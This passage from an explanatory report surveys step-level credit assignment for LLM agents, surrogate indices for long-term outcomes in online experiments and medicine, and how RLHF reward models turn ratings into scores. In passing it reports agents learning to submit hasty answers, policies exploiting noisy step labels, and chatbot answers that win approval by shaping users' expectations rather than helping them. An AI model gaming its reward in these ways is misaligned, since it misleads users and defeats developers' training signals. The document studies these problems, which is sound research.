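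Kazemnejad and colleagues also used such estimates to test PPO's critics on mathematics. The critics were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps, which may explain why GRPO loses so little by having no critic. The researchers also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. That is a reason to grade steps separately, but it makes the effects small compared with the sampling noise. If the policy succeeds half the time and K is 8, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25.

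Sampling also takes a lot of computation. To grade one 20-step solution with eight continuations from each step, the policy writes 160 continuations. These average about half the length of a full solution, so together they contain about as much text as 80 complete attempts. Even so, VinePPO matched the best accuracy of the other methods in as little as a third of the time, because it needed fewer updates. Those tests used school and competition mathematics and models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters.

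The method is harder to use with agents, because restarting an agent halfway through a task means restoring its files and web pages as well as its text. In Alibaba's repository-building task, where attempts last nearly two hours, a continuation from the middle would take about an hour.

### Choosing where to sample

In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) combine a critic with a limited number of continuations and place each one where it will be most useful. Their agents periodically replace their growing history with a summary, which is called compaction. Each stretch between two summaries counts as one step, and the agent can restart from any summary.

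The value of a state s blends the critic's prediction V(s) with the average result Ḡ(s) of the n continuations that start there:

Ṽ(s) = (κ·V(s) + n·Ḡ(s)) / (κ + n)

Jiang and colleagues set κ to 1, so the critic's prediction counts as much as one continuation. If the critic predicts 0.6 and three continuations average 0.2, the blended value is (0.6 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.3. When a continuation passes through another summary, the blended value at that summary is used in place of the final reward. Simply averaging all the final rewards would be misleading, because the method deliberately samples more from some states than from others.

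The change in blended value across a step, plus any reward received, is the advantage for every token the agent wrote in that step. The sampled averages Ḡ(s) are also the critic's training targets, so its estimates improve for later questions.

To choose the next starting point, FOCUS estimates how much one more continuation would reduce the squared error in a state's value:

g = (2κ²·e² + (N − κ)·σ²) / (κ + N)³

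Here N is the number of outcomes already seen from the state, e² is the critic's estimated squared error, and σ² is the estimated variance of the next outcome. The method samples from the state with the highest g. Suppose the critic predicts a 90% chance of success at three states:

| Outcomes seen so far | Estimated chance of success | g |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| One failure | 0.45 | 0.071 |
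| Five failures | 0.15 | 0.008 |

The critic looks most wrong after five failures, but by then the blended estimate already gives more weight to the observed outcomes than to the critic, so a sixth failure would add little. Additional samples are most useful at the state with a single surprising failure. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that sampling wherever the critic's error looked largest performed poorly.

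FOCUS was tested on three benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus requires many searches through a fixed set of documents. In DeonticBench, an agent applies statutes and airline rules to particular cases. In LocBench, it finds the source files responsible for a reported software problem. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion (9B) and 27 billion (27B) parameters.

| Test and model | Untrained | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | FOCUS minus GRPO (90% interval) |
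|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 9B | 29.7 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 7.2 (2.4 to 12.1) |
| DeonticBench, 9B | 45.9 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 | 4.1 (0.6 to 7.7) |
| LocBench, top file, 9B | 62.1 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | 2.3 (−1.2 to 8.1) |
| DeonticBench, 27B | 73.4 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 2.0 (−1.2 to 5.3) |

Only the BrowseComp-Plus result is reasonably secure. The DeonticBench interval for the smaller model barely excludes zero, and the more usual 95% interval would probably include zero. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't measure how much the result would change if someone repeated the training. All three methods had the same budget for generated text, but FOCUS also had to train and run a critic.

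The comparison with VinePPO is less fair than it looks because VinePPO used only one continuation per state to stay within the budget, so each sampled value was a single outcome instead of an average. Choosing where to sample seems to matter more than having a critic. When Jiang and colleagues kept the critic but picked the starting points at random, accuracy on DeonticBench was 52.7%, about the same as GRPO's.

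Jiang and colleagues also noticed that late in training, GRPO's agents made far fewer tool calls and often submitted an answer right after a compaction, before they had read enough. Agents trained with FOCUS or VinePPO kept reading. The researchers suspect the cause is GRPO's single grade per attempt, because when a hasty answer happens to be right, GRPO reinforces submitting early along with every other action in the attempt.

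### Predicting returns and ranking actions

A critic can predict returns fairly well and still be useless for choosing actions. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Outcomes to Steps*, using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They sampled several possible actions from the same point in a task, played each one out repeatedly, and checked whether PPO's critic ranked the actions in the same order as the results. The critic's rankings were less accurate farther from the end of the task, and close to chance in the most distant third.

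One likely reason is that returns vary mostly between tasks. A critic that can tell easy tasks from hard ones already predicts returns well, and a single action early in a long task changes its prediction very little.

Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic, the probability p that the agent will eventually complete the task. An action earns credit according to how p changes afterwards, p_{t+1} − p_t, and the method adds up later changes as generalised advantage estimation adds up TD errors. The total advantage is

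Â = Â_return + β·c·Â_success

where β is a constant and c measures how reliable the success predictions currently are. To compute c, the method multiplies two scores between 0 and 1. One compares the squared error of the predictions with that of always guessing the average success rate, and the other is the share of the variation in success that the predictions explain. If both are 0.4, c is 0.16, so a mediocre predictor has little influence on the policy.

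With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.4% for PPO and 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop it completed 83.8%, compared with 68.7% and 66.1%. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from predicting success. When the only reward is 1 for completing the task and there is no discounting, the critic's success output predicts the same quantity as its other output. On BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, SCALE scored 51.75% with its success output and 43.25% without it, while PPO scored 36.25%. Something else in the implementation must explain why SCALE beat PPO even without the success output, perhaps that SCALE gives all the tokens of an action the same advantage.

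### Step credit without a critic

Several methods from 2026 score individual steps without training a critic. Some build on GiGPO, a 2025 method that finds states reached in more than one attempt at a task and compares what happened next in each attempt.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, merge all the attempts at a task into one graph, in which identical states become a single point. They estimate the chance of success Φ at each state from the states that followed it, with a small discount so that detours cost something. The credit for moving from s to s′ is

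log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s)

If a state has a 40% chance of success, an action scores +0.69 if it leads to a state with an 80% chance and −0.69 if it leads to one with a 20% chance. A good early action can therefore get credit even if the attempt later fails. The derivation assumes that each action has one definite result and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. Zhu and colleagues report gains over GRPO of up to 24.6 percentage points on ALFWorld.

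*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the program that checks the final result to assign credit to individual actions. A checker for a flight-booking task might test whether the agent made a booking, stayed within the budget and chose the right route. VICT records which action settled each test and adjusts only that action's advantage. Where it can't link a test to an action, it leaves GRPO's advantage unchanged. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 91.0% on ALFWorld, against 72.8% for GRPO. An engineer has to expose the checker's separate tests, so VICT can't be used with a black-box checker.

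*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes a grade for the whole attempt with a GiGPO-style grade for each step. The method, GACA, gives more weight to the step's grade when the agent's response was improbable compared with its other responses in that attempt. With the smaller model, it reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt lowered GACA's score to 88.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, at the checkpoint that scored best in validation.

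The same experiments show why scores from different papers are hard to compare. With the step grades switched off, GACA is similar to GRPO, yet it scored 85.9%. The GRPO score listed beside it, 72.8%, comes from an earlier paper and also appears in the tables for SCALE and VICT. The training setup, including how long training lasts, can therefore account for about 13 points, more than the gap between most of the rival methods.

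A fairer comparison is between methods that one team ran under the same conditions. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, Liu and colleagues measured 49.1% for SCALE and 50.4% for SeeUPO, a critic-free method, both with an 8-billion-parameter model. On BFCL-v4, SCALE did better, with 51.8% to SeeUPO's 46.3%. GRPO scored much lower than both, with 31.7% on AppWorld and 37.8% on BFCL-v4. The evidence that finer credit helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has to come from a critic.

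The critic-free methods still estimate values. GraphHCA stores the current policy's success rate for each state instead of using a network to predict it. This works in ALFWorld because there are only a few rooms and objects, so different attempts reach the same states. Two attempts at writing a large program seldom produce identical files, so stored values would rarely apply, while a critic can at least make a prediction for a state it has never seen. A critic also makes it possible to train on one attempt per question, which avoids the delay of waiting for a whole group of long attempts. Jiang and colleagues point to SAO, a 2026 method that went back to using a critic for this reason.

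### Where process reward models get their labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers usually train it in advance, then use it to choose among finished answers or to provide rewards during reinforcement learning. The usual training loss for a solution with n steps is

−Σ [y_i·log r_i + (1 − y_i)·log(1 − r_i)]

where r_i is the model's score for step i and y_i is the label. What the score means depends on where the labels come from.

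Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people mark the individual steps of solutions to competition problems to produce the PRM800K dataset. Math-Shepherd replaced the people with a model that finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label reflects how often the model reaches the right answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind correctness labels and the second kind value labels.

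A person's label for a step can disagree with the score estimated by sampling continuations from it. Suppose a solution correctly sets up a proof by induction, but the model that writes the continuations completes such proofs only 10% of the time. A person would mark the step as correct, but sampling would score it 0.1. If another solution contains an arithmetic slip that the model corrects in 70% of continuations, a person would mark that step as wrong, but sampling would score it 0.7.

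A process reward model trained on sampled labels is in effect a frozen critic for the policy that wrote the continuations, because each label estimates V(s) for that policy. A step that sets up a proof by induction might get a low label from a policy that rarely completes the proof, but 0.9 from a stronger one that completes it 90% of the time. If a developer uses a reward model built on the weaker policy's labels to train a policy that is learning induction, the step will keep getting low scores even after it has become a good choice. VinePPO also samples continuations, but it draws new ones from the current policy at every update, so its estimates change as the policy improves.

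Jia and colleagues showed that Q-values are unsafe to use as rewards. Success rates are also Q-values, so some developers instead label each step with its advantage, which is how much the step changes the success rate.

Human labels don't depend on a policy's abilities, but they are expensive, and a true but pointless step can get the same label as the key idea. Some process reward models have two outputs, one for whether the step is correct and one for the chance of finishing from there. Other methods need less sampling. OmegaPRM, for example, uses binary search to look for the first mistake, so it samples from about six places instead of 64 in a 64-step solution. The search can identify the wrong step if the model often recovers from its mistakes.

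According to the survey, process reward models, which score each step, are often better than models that score only the whole solution at choosing among candidate answers or guiding a search. Their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Rewarding the final outcome sometimes works better, partly because step labels are noisy and a policy can learn to exploit their errors.

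## Can early signals predict outcomes that arrive weeks or months later?

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that large online platforms each run 10,000 or more experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months. The platforms often care about later outcomes, such as whether a subscriber is still paying next year, so they rely on early signals, such as how much people watch in the first week. Doctors do the same when they judge a cancer drug by the size of the tumour. Such predictions depend on a link between the early signal and the outcome, and the change being tested can alter that link.

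### The surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for using an early signal in place of a later outcome. Once we know a patient's early signal, also knowing their treatment must not help us predict their outcome. If tumour size meets this condition, patients whose tumours have shrunk to two centimetres have the same prospects whether they took the drug or a placebo. The simplest explanation would be that the drug affects survival only by shrinking the tumour.

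A single signal rarely meets the condition, because most treatments work in several ways. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one forecast. Their method needs an experiment, which records who got the treatment and what their early signals were, and historical data on people whose final outcomes are already known. The surrogate index is the average outcome Y, in the historical data, of people with the same early signals S and the same background characteristics X:

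Ỹ = E_historical[Y | S, X]

A regression or machine-learning model usually computes the index, Ỹ. The estimated long-term effect is then the average index in the treatment group minus the average index in the control group. The method can evaluate a new treatment because nobody in the historical data needs to have received it.

The estimate is correct on average under three assumptions. First, treatment must be assigned at random, at least among people with the same background, so that the groups don't differ at the start. Second, Prentice's condition, called surrogacy, must hold for the whole set of signals. Third, comparability requires that people with the same signals and background have the same average outcome in the experiment as in the historical data. A recession could break comparability by making people with a given starting wage more likely to lose their jobs. A researcher can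 guarantee random assignment, but surrogacy and comparability concern outcomes nobody has seen yet. Hung and Chen (2026) point out in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the signals, researchers can't detect this from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

A surrogate index can work well over long periods. Athey and colleagues applied one to a job-training experiment in California with nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than when using the real outcomes. Matching that precision with the real outcomes would take about 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment that are unrelated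 to the training. That precision can mislead because, as Sigerson and colleagues note, the error bars don't include the possibility that the index's assumptions are wrong.

### When the signal improves and the outcome gets worse

Suppose that 30% of a streaming service's new users finish three episodes in their first week, and 50% of those users are still subscribed a year later, compared with 20% of the other users. Overall retention is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%. The service then tests a change that raises the share who finish three episodes to 40%. The index applies the historical rates to this new share and predicts retention of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%.

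But suppose the change was autoplay, which starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it. The extra 10% finished three episodes because the episodes kept playing, and they don't like the service any more than before. Autoplay also annoys everyone except the original enthusiasts, so only 15% of the rest stay.

| Users | Share | Retention before | Index's prediction | Actual retention with autoplay |
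|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish three episodes anyway | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Finish three only because of autoplay | 10% | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Finish fewer than three | 60% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Everyone | 100% | 29% | 32% | 25.5% |

The service expects retention to rise by 3 percentage points, but it falls by 3.5. It falls because autoplay annoys some viewers, which lowers retention without lowering the number of episodes people finish. If autoplay had annoyed nobody, retention would have stayed at 29% despite the extra completions.

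Both untestable assumptions fail here. Among users who finish three episodes, 50% of those without autoplay stay, compared with only about 41% of those with it, so knowing who had autoplay still helps predict who will leave. The historical rate of 50% also no longer applies. A service could detect both failures by waiting a year, but the index was meant to avoid that wait.

A treatment can improve a signal that normally goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart-attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress those beats. CAST tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths, and found that they increased them. The trial randomised only patients whose premature beats the drugs could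 suppress, so the drugs did improve the signal.

After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths. An interim analysis had already found 3.6 times as many deaths from irregular rhythms on the drugs as on placebo, according to Pratt and Moye in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*. The researchers stopped both drugs early and continued with a third, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of both phases, explains that they eventually stopped moricizine too, because it caused excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and had little chance of improving long-term survival. The drugs evidently affected the heart in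 ways that a count of premature beats didn't capture.

### Links that come from something else

A surrogate index can fail even when the treatment has no hidden side effect. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of free time. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Some of the link between watching and staying therefore comes from free time, which a change that gets people to watch more won't increase.

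Suppose half of a service's subscribers have plenty of free time, watch 20 hours a week, and stay 95% of the time. The other half watch 5 hours a week and stay 60% of the time. In the historical data, each extra hour of viewing goes with 2.3 percentage points more retention. A redesign then adds two hours a week for the first group, whose retention stays at 95%. The second group watches half an hour less, and its retention drops to 58%. Average viewing rises by 0.75 hours, so the index predicts a gain of 1.75 points, but actual retention falls by 1 point.

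A company that has run many experiments can use them to learn how an early signal relates to the final outcome. For each past experiment, it compares the effect on the signal with the effect on the outcome. Random assignment gave the two groups the same amount of free time on average, so free time shouldn't create a link between the two effects.

In small experiments, however, chance can still create a misleading link between early and later outcomes. If the treatment group happens to contain more people with free time, viewing and retention will both look better there, and a model fitted to hundreds of such experiments will reproduce the link. Sigerson and colleagues suggest showing this by shuffling the treatment labels so that no experiment has any real effect. The estimated effects on viewing and retention will still be strongly related. One remedy is to split each experiment's users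 at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the final effect in the other. A chance imbalance in one half is unrelated to any imbalance in the other, so it no longer creates a false link. Bibaut and colleagues extend this idea to flexible models.

To estimate an index of early signals from experimental effects alone, a company needs at least as many long-running experiments as the index has signals, and few companies have enough relevant ones.

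### How often short tests give the right answer

Netflix has published one of the largest checks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, took 1,098 new versions of its personalisation algorithms from 200 tests. They asked whether an index based on the first 14 days would have led to the same conclusions as measuring all 63 days. Their index is an "auto-surrogate", meaning that it predicts a measure from earlier values of the same measure:

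predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

where Y₁ to Y₁₄ are a member's values on each of the first 14 days. The researchers fitted the weights β either to the same members' behavior before the test or to data from a similar test.

The two methods agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version had a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect or neither. That sounds better than it is, because most versions had no significant effect. In the 63-day data, about 79% didn't, so a rule that always answered "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. (The paper's figures don't quite fit together. It gives the share without a significant effect as 86.5% for the index, and a gap of 7.5 points between the two shares would limit agreement to 92.5%.)

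The index's precision and recall are more informative about which versions to launch. Of the versions that would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit over 63 days (precision). These made up 65% of all versions with a significant benefit over 63 days (recall). For every 100 versions worth launching, then, using the index would lead to launching 65 of them and about 17 others. No version selected using the index was significantly harmful over 63 days.

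Missing a third of the good versions may be acceptable if shorter tests let Netflix run more of them. It would have to run about 53% more tests to find as many good versions as before, and cutting each test from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many. The comparison favours the index in one respect, because the first 14 days, which the index already covers, make up 22% of the 63-day average it is predicting. Nine weeks is also short compared with the years a company hopes to keep a subscriber.

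*The Boston Globe* used a surrogate index to decide which subscribers should get a discount. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes an August 2018 experiment on about 45,000 digital subscribers. For eight weeks, 806 of them paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93. The early signals were six months of each subscriber's payments and the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website, and the index used these to predict revenue over three years. The researchers then trained a policy to decide whether to offer a subscriber the discount based on their characteristics.

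The index can be less accurate when it is used to choose actions than when it is used to estimate the size of an effect. It only has to identify the better action for each person, so an index that doubles every effect leads to the same choices as a perfect one. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy loses value only where the index picks the worse action. The loss is then the true difference between the two actions, so it is small for people for whom the actions are nearly equal.

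After 18 months, the researchers could compare this approach with a policy trained on real 18-month revenue. The index-based policy earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. A policy trained directly on early revenue did no better than offering no discounts, perhaps because a discount always reduces revenue at first. An index based on only one month of data also did no better than offering no discounts. The discount had not expired by then, so no subscriber had reacted to the full price returning.

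Yang and colleagues estimate a total benefit of $4–5 million over three years, including a second experiment with six different offers. They used the surrogate index itself to forecast that figure, so the 18-month comparison is better evidence. That comparison does not rule out a loss of up to $24 per subscriber from using the index instead of waiting.

### Where reversals happen

Sigerson and colleagues held a one-day workshop with 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Microsoft, for example, had reported that it couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The participants also agreed that it is often hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same measure the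 company cares about in the long run.

They named three situations in which reversals are more common. One is a change to the quality or relevance of content. When Facebook removed several quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, removing the rules against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements had the largest effects. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts appearing on their screens, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

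Early signals can also mislead in games that push players hard to spend money, because revenue rises at first and then players leave. In pricing tests, how far ahead customers book can bias the results. These cases matter when training a policy on early signals, since clickbait and aggressive selling are easy ways to raise those signals.

Effects change in size over time much more often than they reverse. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At Pandora, a music service, the effect of playing more advertisements was sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A change in size alone can alter a decision, because a company has to weigh the effect against costs.

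The workshop's view that reversals are rare rests partly on the companies' unpublished experience, and participants agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. The available tests are also a biased sample. Companies usually stop a test early if the change looks very good or very bad, so they know little about the long-run effects of changes with large early effects. A policy that maximises an early signal will favour those changes.

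### Updating the forecast as results come in

The surrogate index makes one forecast at a fixed time, but information about the outcome often arrives gradually. For example, a service that wants to know on how many of the next 60 days people will listen to a podcast learns a little more each day. *Impatient Bandits*, by Zhang and colleagues at Spotify, calls this progressive feedback. In the simulations described earlier, learning from it worked better than waiting 60 days or rewarding next-day returns.

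Their method starts with a belief about how listeners will respond to a new show on each of the 60 days. The belief consists of an average and a measure of uncertainty for every day, plus the correlations between days, all learned from older shows. When the first few days of data arrive, a calculation called a Bayesian filter updates the belief about the remaining days. With one early measure e and one later measure y, the update is

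new estimate of y = μ_y + [c / (s² + v/n)] · (ē − μ_e)

where μ_y and μ_e are the averages for past shows, ē is the early result for the new show, and c is the covariance of the two measures across shows. The quantity s² is the variance of the early measure across shows, v is the variance among individual listeners, and n is the number of listeners so far. The 2023 version of *Impatient Bandits* gives the general form, which handles all 60 days at once and listeners who started on different dates.

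Suppose that on average 20% of a show's new listeners come back the next day, with a standard deviation across shows of 5 percentage points. On a typical day in the second month, 10% listen, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between the two measures is 0.8. A new show then gets 30% of its listeners to return the next day:

| New listeners so far | Estimate for the second month | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
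|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 10.9% | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 13.9% | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 16.4% | 2.4 points |

The filter gives the good result little weight when there are few listeners, because it could easily be luck, and much more weight when there are 10,000. But the uncertainty stops falling at 2.4 points, because next-day returns predict the second month only imperfectly. Only data from later days can reduce it further.

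The algorithm uses the remaining uncertainty to decide what to recommend, through a method called Thompson sampling. For each recommendation, it draws a random value from its probability distribution for each show and picks the show with the highest draw. Suppose the new show has 100 listeners, and an older show is known to reach 12%, give or take 0.5 points. The new show will then have the higher draw about 73% of the time. As more data arrive, the draws cluster around the true values, and the better show almost always has the highest draw.

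Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the algorithm loses by recommending the wrong shows. The limit depends on how much the early data reveal about the final reward, which they call the value of progressive feedback. Each unit of this value divides the limit by e, or about 2.7. In the example with 10,000 listeners, early data cut the uncertainty from 4 points to 2.4, which lowers the limit by 40%.

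The benefit depends on what the filter has learned from older shows. When the researchers replaced the learned prior with an uninformative one, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited 60 days. The method therefore suits a company that releases many similar products, but offers little help with the first product of its kind.

Spotify then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users on a shelf of recommended podcasts. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that a user would try the show multiplied by the number of days they would then listen to it. The standard version learned those listening days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a fixed default. The new version used the filter. For recently released shows, it led to over 50% more listening days per recommendation seen, counted over the next 60 days. Across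 all shows, the increase was 7%, and listening minutes rose by over 10%. Users tried slightly fewer new shows, so a company judging the test by that early signal would have rejected the better version.

Spotify's live test is strong evidence for the filter because it measured the real 60-day outcome. The live version always ranked shows by its best estimates and never deliberately explored, so the test doesn't evaluate Thompson sampling. The filter also keeps receiving real outcomes, so a show's estimate falls if its early listeners stop listening.

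### Rewarding early signals directly

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has trained its ranking models to optimize for early signals of retention. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for signals worth rewarding. They studied people who had used Pinterest at most one day a week for two weeks, and tried to predict from a single day's activity who would use it at least three days a week for the next two weeks. About 4% did. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, a model with about a thousand candidate signals ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

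Several obvious signals were misleading. People who clicked on more Pins were more likely to become regular users, but largely because they had seen more Pins. When the researchers divided clicks by the number of Pins seen and compared the result with each person's usual rate, people who clicked at a higher rate than usual were less likely to become regular users. Lightly sampling many topics also changed from a good sign to a bad one after this adjustment. Saving Pins and following a chain of related Pins remained good signs.

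The main reward adds up the value of what a user does after opening a recommended Pin, such as saving or downloading other Pins. This discounted return stops at the end of the session, so it is available the same day. A second reward penalises Pins that people open and close almost at once, and a third favours Pins on topics that are new to the user.

The first launch of the penalty shows how an early signal can mislead even after careful screening. The team counted any visit to a Pin shorter than one second as a bad sign if nothing useful followed. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were coming back less. A half-second cutoff worked better for them. With separate cutoffs for frequent and less frequent users, successful sessions rose 0.16% in a month-long test, and the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups.

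The other gains were similarly small. Rewarding downloads and screenshots later in the session raised successful sessions by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%. The increase in weekly users is better evidence of retention, because Pinterest counts a session as successful if it includes an action such as a save or a download, and the reward is designed to produce those actions. The tests lasted only three or four weeks, so they can't show whether people stayed for months.

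### Choosing a change and training a policy

Most of this evidence comes from decisions among a few options. Netflix used its index to accept or reject versions that engineers had already built, and *The Boston Globe* chose between a discount and no discount, then among seven options. With so few options, an index can cause harm only if one of them happens to raise the early signal without improving the outcome.

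Suppose one in a thousand possible changes has an inflated predicted outcome. A company that tests three changes has about a 0.3% chance of including one. A program that searches 10,000 changes for the highest predicted outcome will find about ten, and they are likely to be near the top of its list. Training a policy on a surrogate is also a search for high predictions, and optimizing the surrogate more strongly makes these errors matter more. The same applies when the surrogate is a learned model of people's responses, such as Meta's reward model of user reactions.

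One workshop participant described how a search can break a surrogate that has worked for years. In past experiments, people who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60. A team told to raise activity on day 7 can send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60, because the earlier link came from people who returned by choice. The workshop participants reported that surrogates work well only for experiments like those they were learned from, and training a policy keeps producing new kinds.

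Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the policy keeps acting after the early signal is measured. Two policies might treat a patient identically for 11 months and differ only in the twelfth, so no signal from the first 11 months could tell them apart. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) concludes that standard surrogacy will fail in most reinforcement learning settings. A permanent change to a website has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

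Nam and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, which involves only the old policy and one new one. Given the same early history, the two must earn the same reward on average from then on, even if they take different actions. For instance, a new drug might help more patients recover in the first five days, while patients who have recovered do equally well afterwards under either treatment. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, the first 10% of each episode was enough to predict whether a new policy would do better than the old one, even when the assumption didn't hold exactly. But the assumption covers only one fixed new policy, and training changes the policy with every update, so an early signal that was reliable for the first version may not be reliable for later ones.

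## What do reward models trained on people's reactions predict?

A streaming service can eventually count who is still subscribed, but a chatbot's developer rarely finds out whether the recipe it suggested worked or the job application it helped with succeeded. The developer can quickly collect large numbers of people's reactions to the chatbot's answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to those reactions, then trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score.

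### From comparisons to a score

In the usual form of RLHF, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, converts the gap between two numbers into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices.

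Suppose three out of four raters prefer answer A to answer B. The best fit gives A a score that is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit exactly as well as scores of 101.1 and 100, so only score differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. The difference reflects how often people prefer A, not how much the choice matters. If 95% of raters find an answer slightly more pleasant, its score will be about 2.9 higher, even if the other answer would have saved one reader in twenty from a serious mistake.

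The policy π then maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

average r − β·KL(π‖π₀)

If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, the best policy with β at 1 gives A three times as often as B, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.5 the ratio is 9 to 1, and with β at 0.1 it is about 59,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore makes the policy give the raters' preferred answer almost every time, even when only a modest majority preferred it.

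Raters often disagree. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. A reward model matched the verdict of one annotator picked at random 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% it scored before training on such comparisons. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to 71%.

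### A rating is a forecast

A rater can see at once whether a poem rhymes, but the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot in early April whether to move her tomato seedlings outside. One answer is that spring has come early and the plants will thrive. The other is that a late frost may come and she should wait three weeks. If she has to choose between the answers immediately, she has to predict which one would lead to a better harvest.

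*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people who rate unfinished behaviour judge where they expect it to lead, so it is a mistake to treat their choices as a record of immediate reward.

A surrogate index also forecasts an outcome from early evidence, but its formula stays the same whatever the treatment does. The gardener's forecast depends on the answer she is judging, because most of what she knows about the frost comes from the chatbot. An answer can win her approval by improving the harvest or by making her expect a better one, and the second is often easier. Training on forecasts is dangerous when the forecaster relies on the policy for information. Forecasts aren't bad training signals in themselves, and a method called MONA deliberately uses an overseer's forecasts.

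In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how people's ratings of chatbot conversations change once they have had time to act on them. Their browser extension asked people to rate a conversation, then asked again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that the employer had repealed it.

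The study is too small to support firm conclusions. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and testing five qualities would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in five. Homework made up 69% of the conversations, so few can have had serious consequences.

### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

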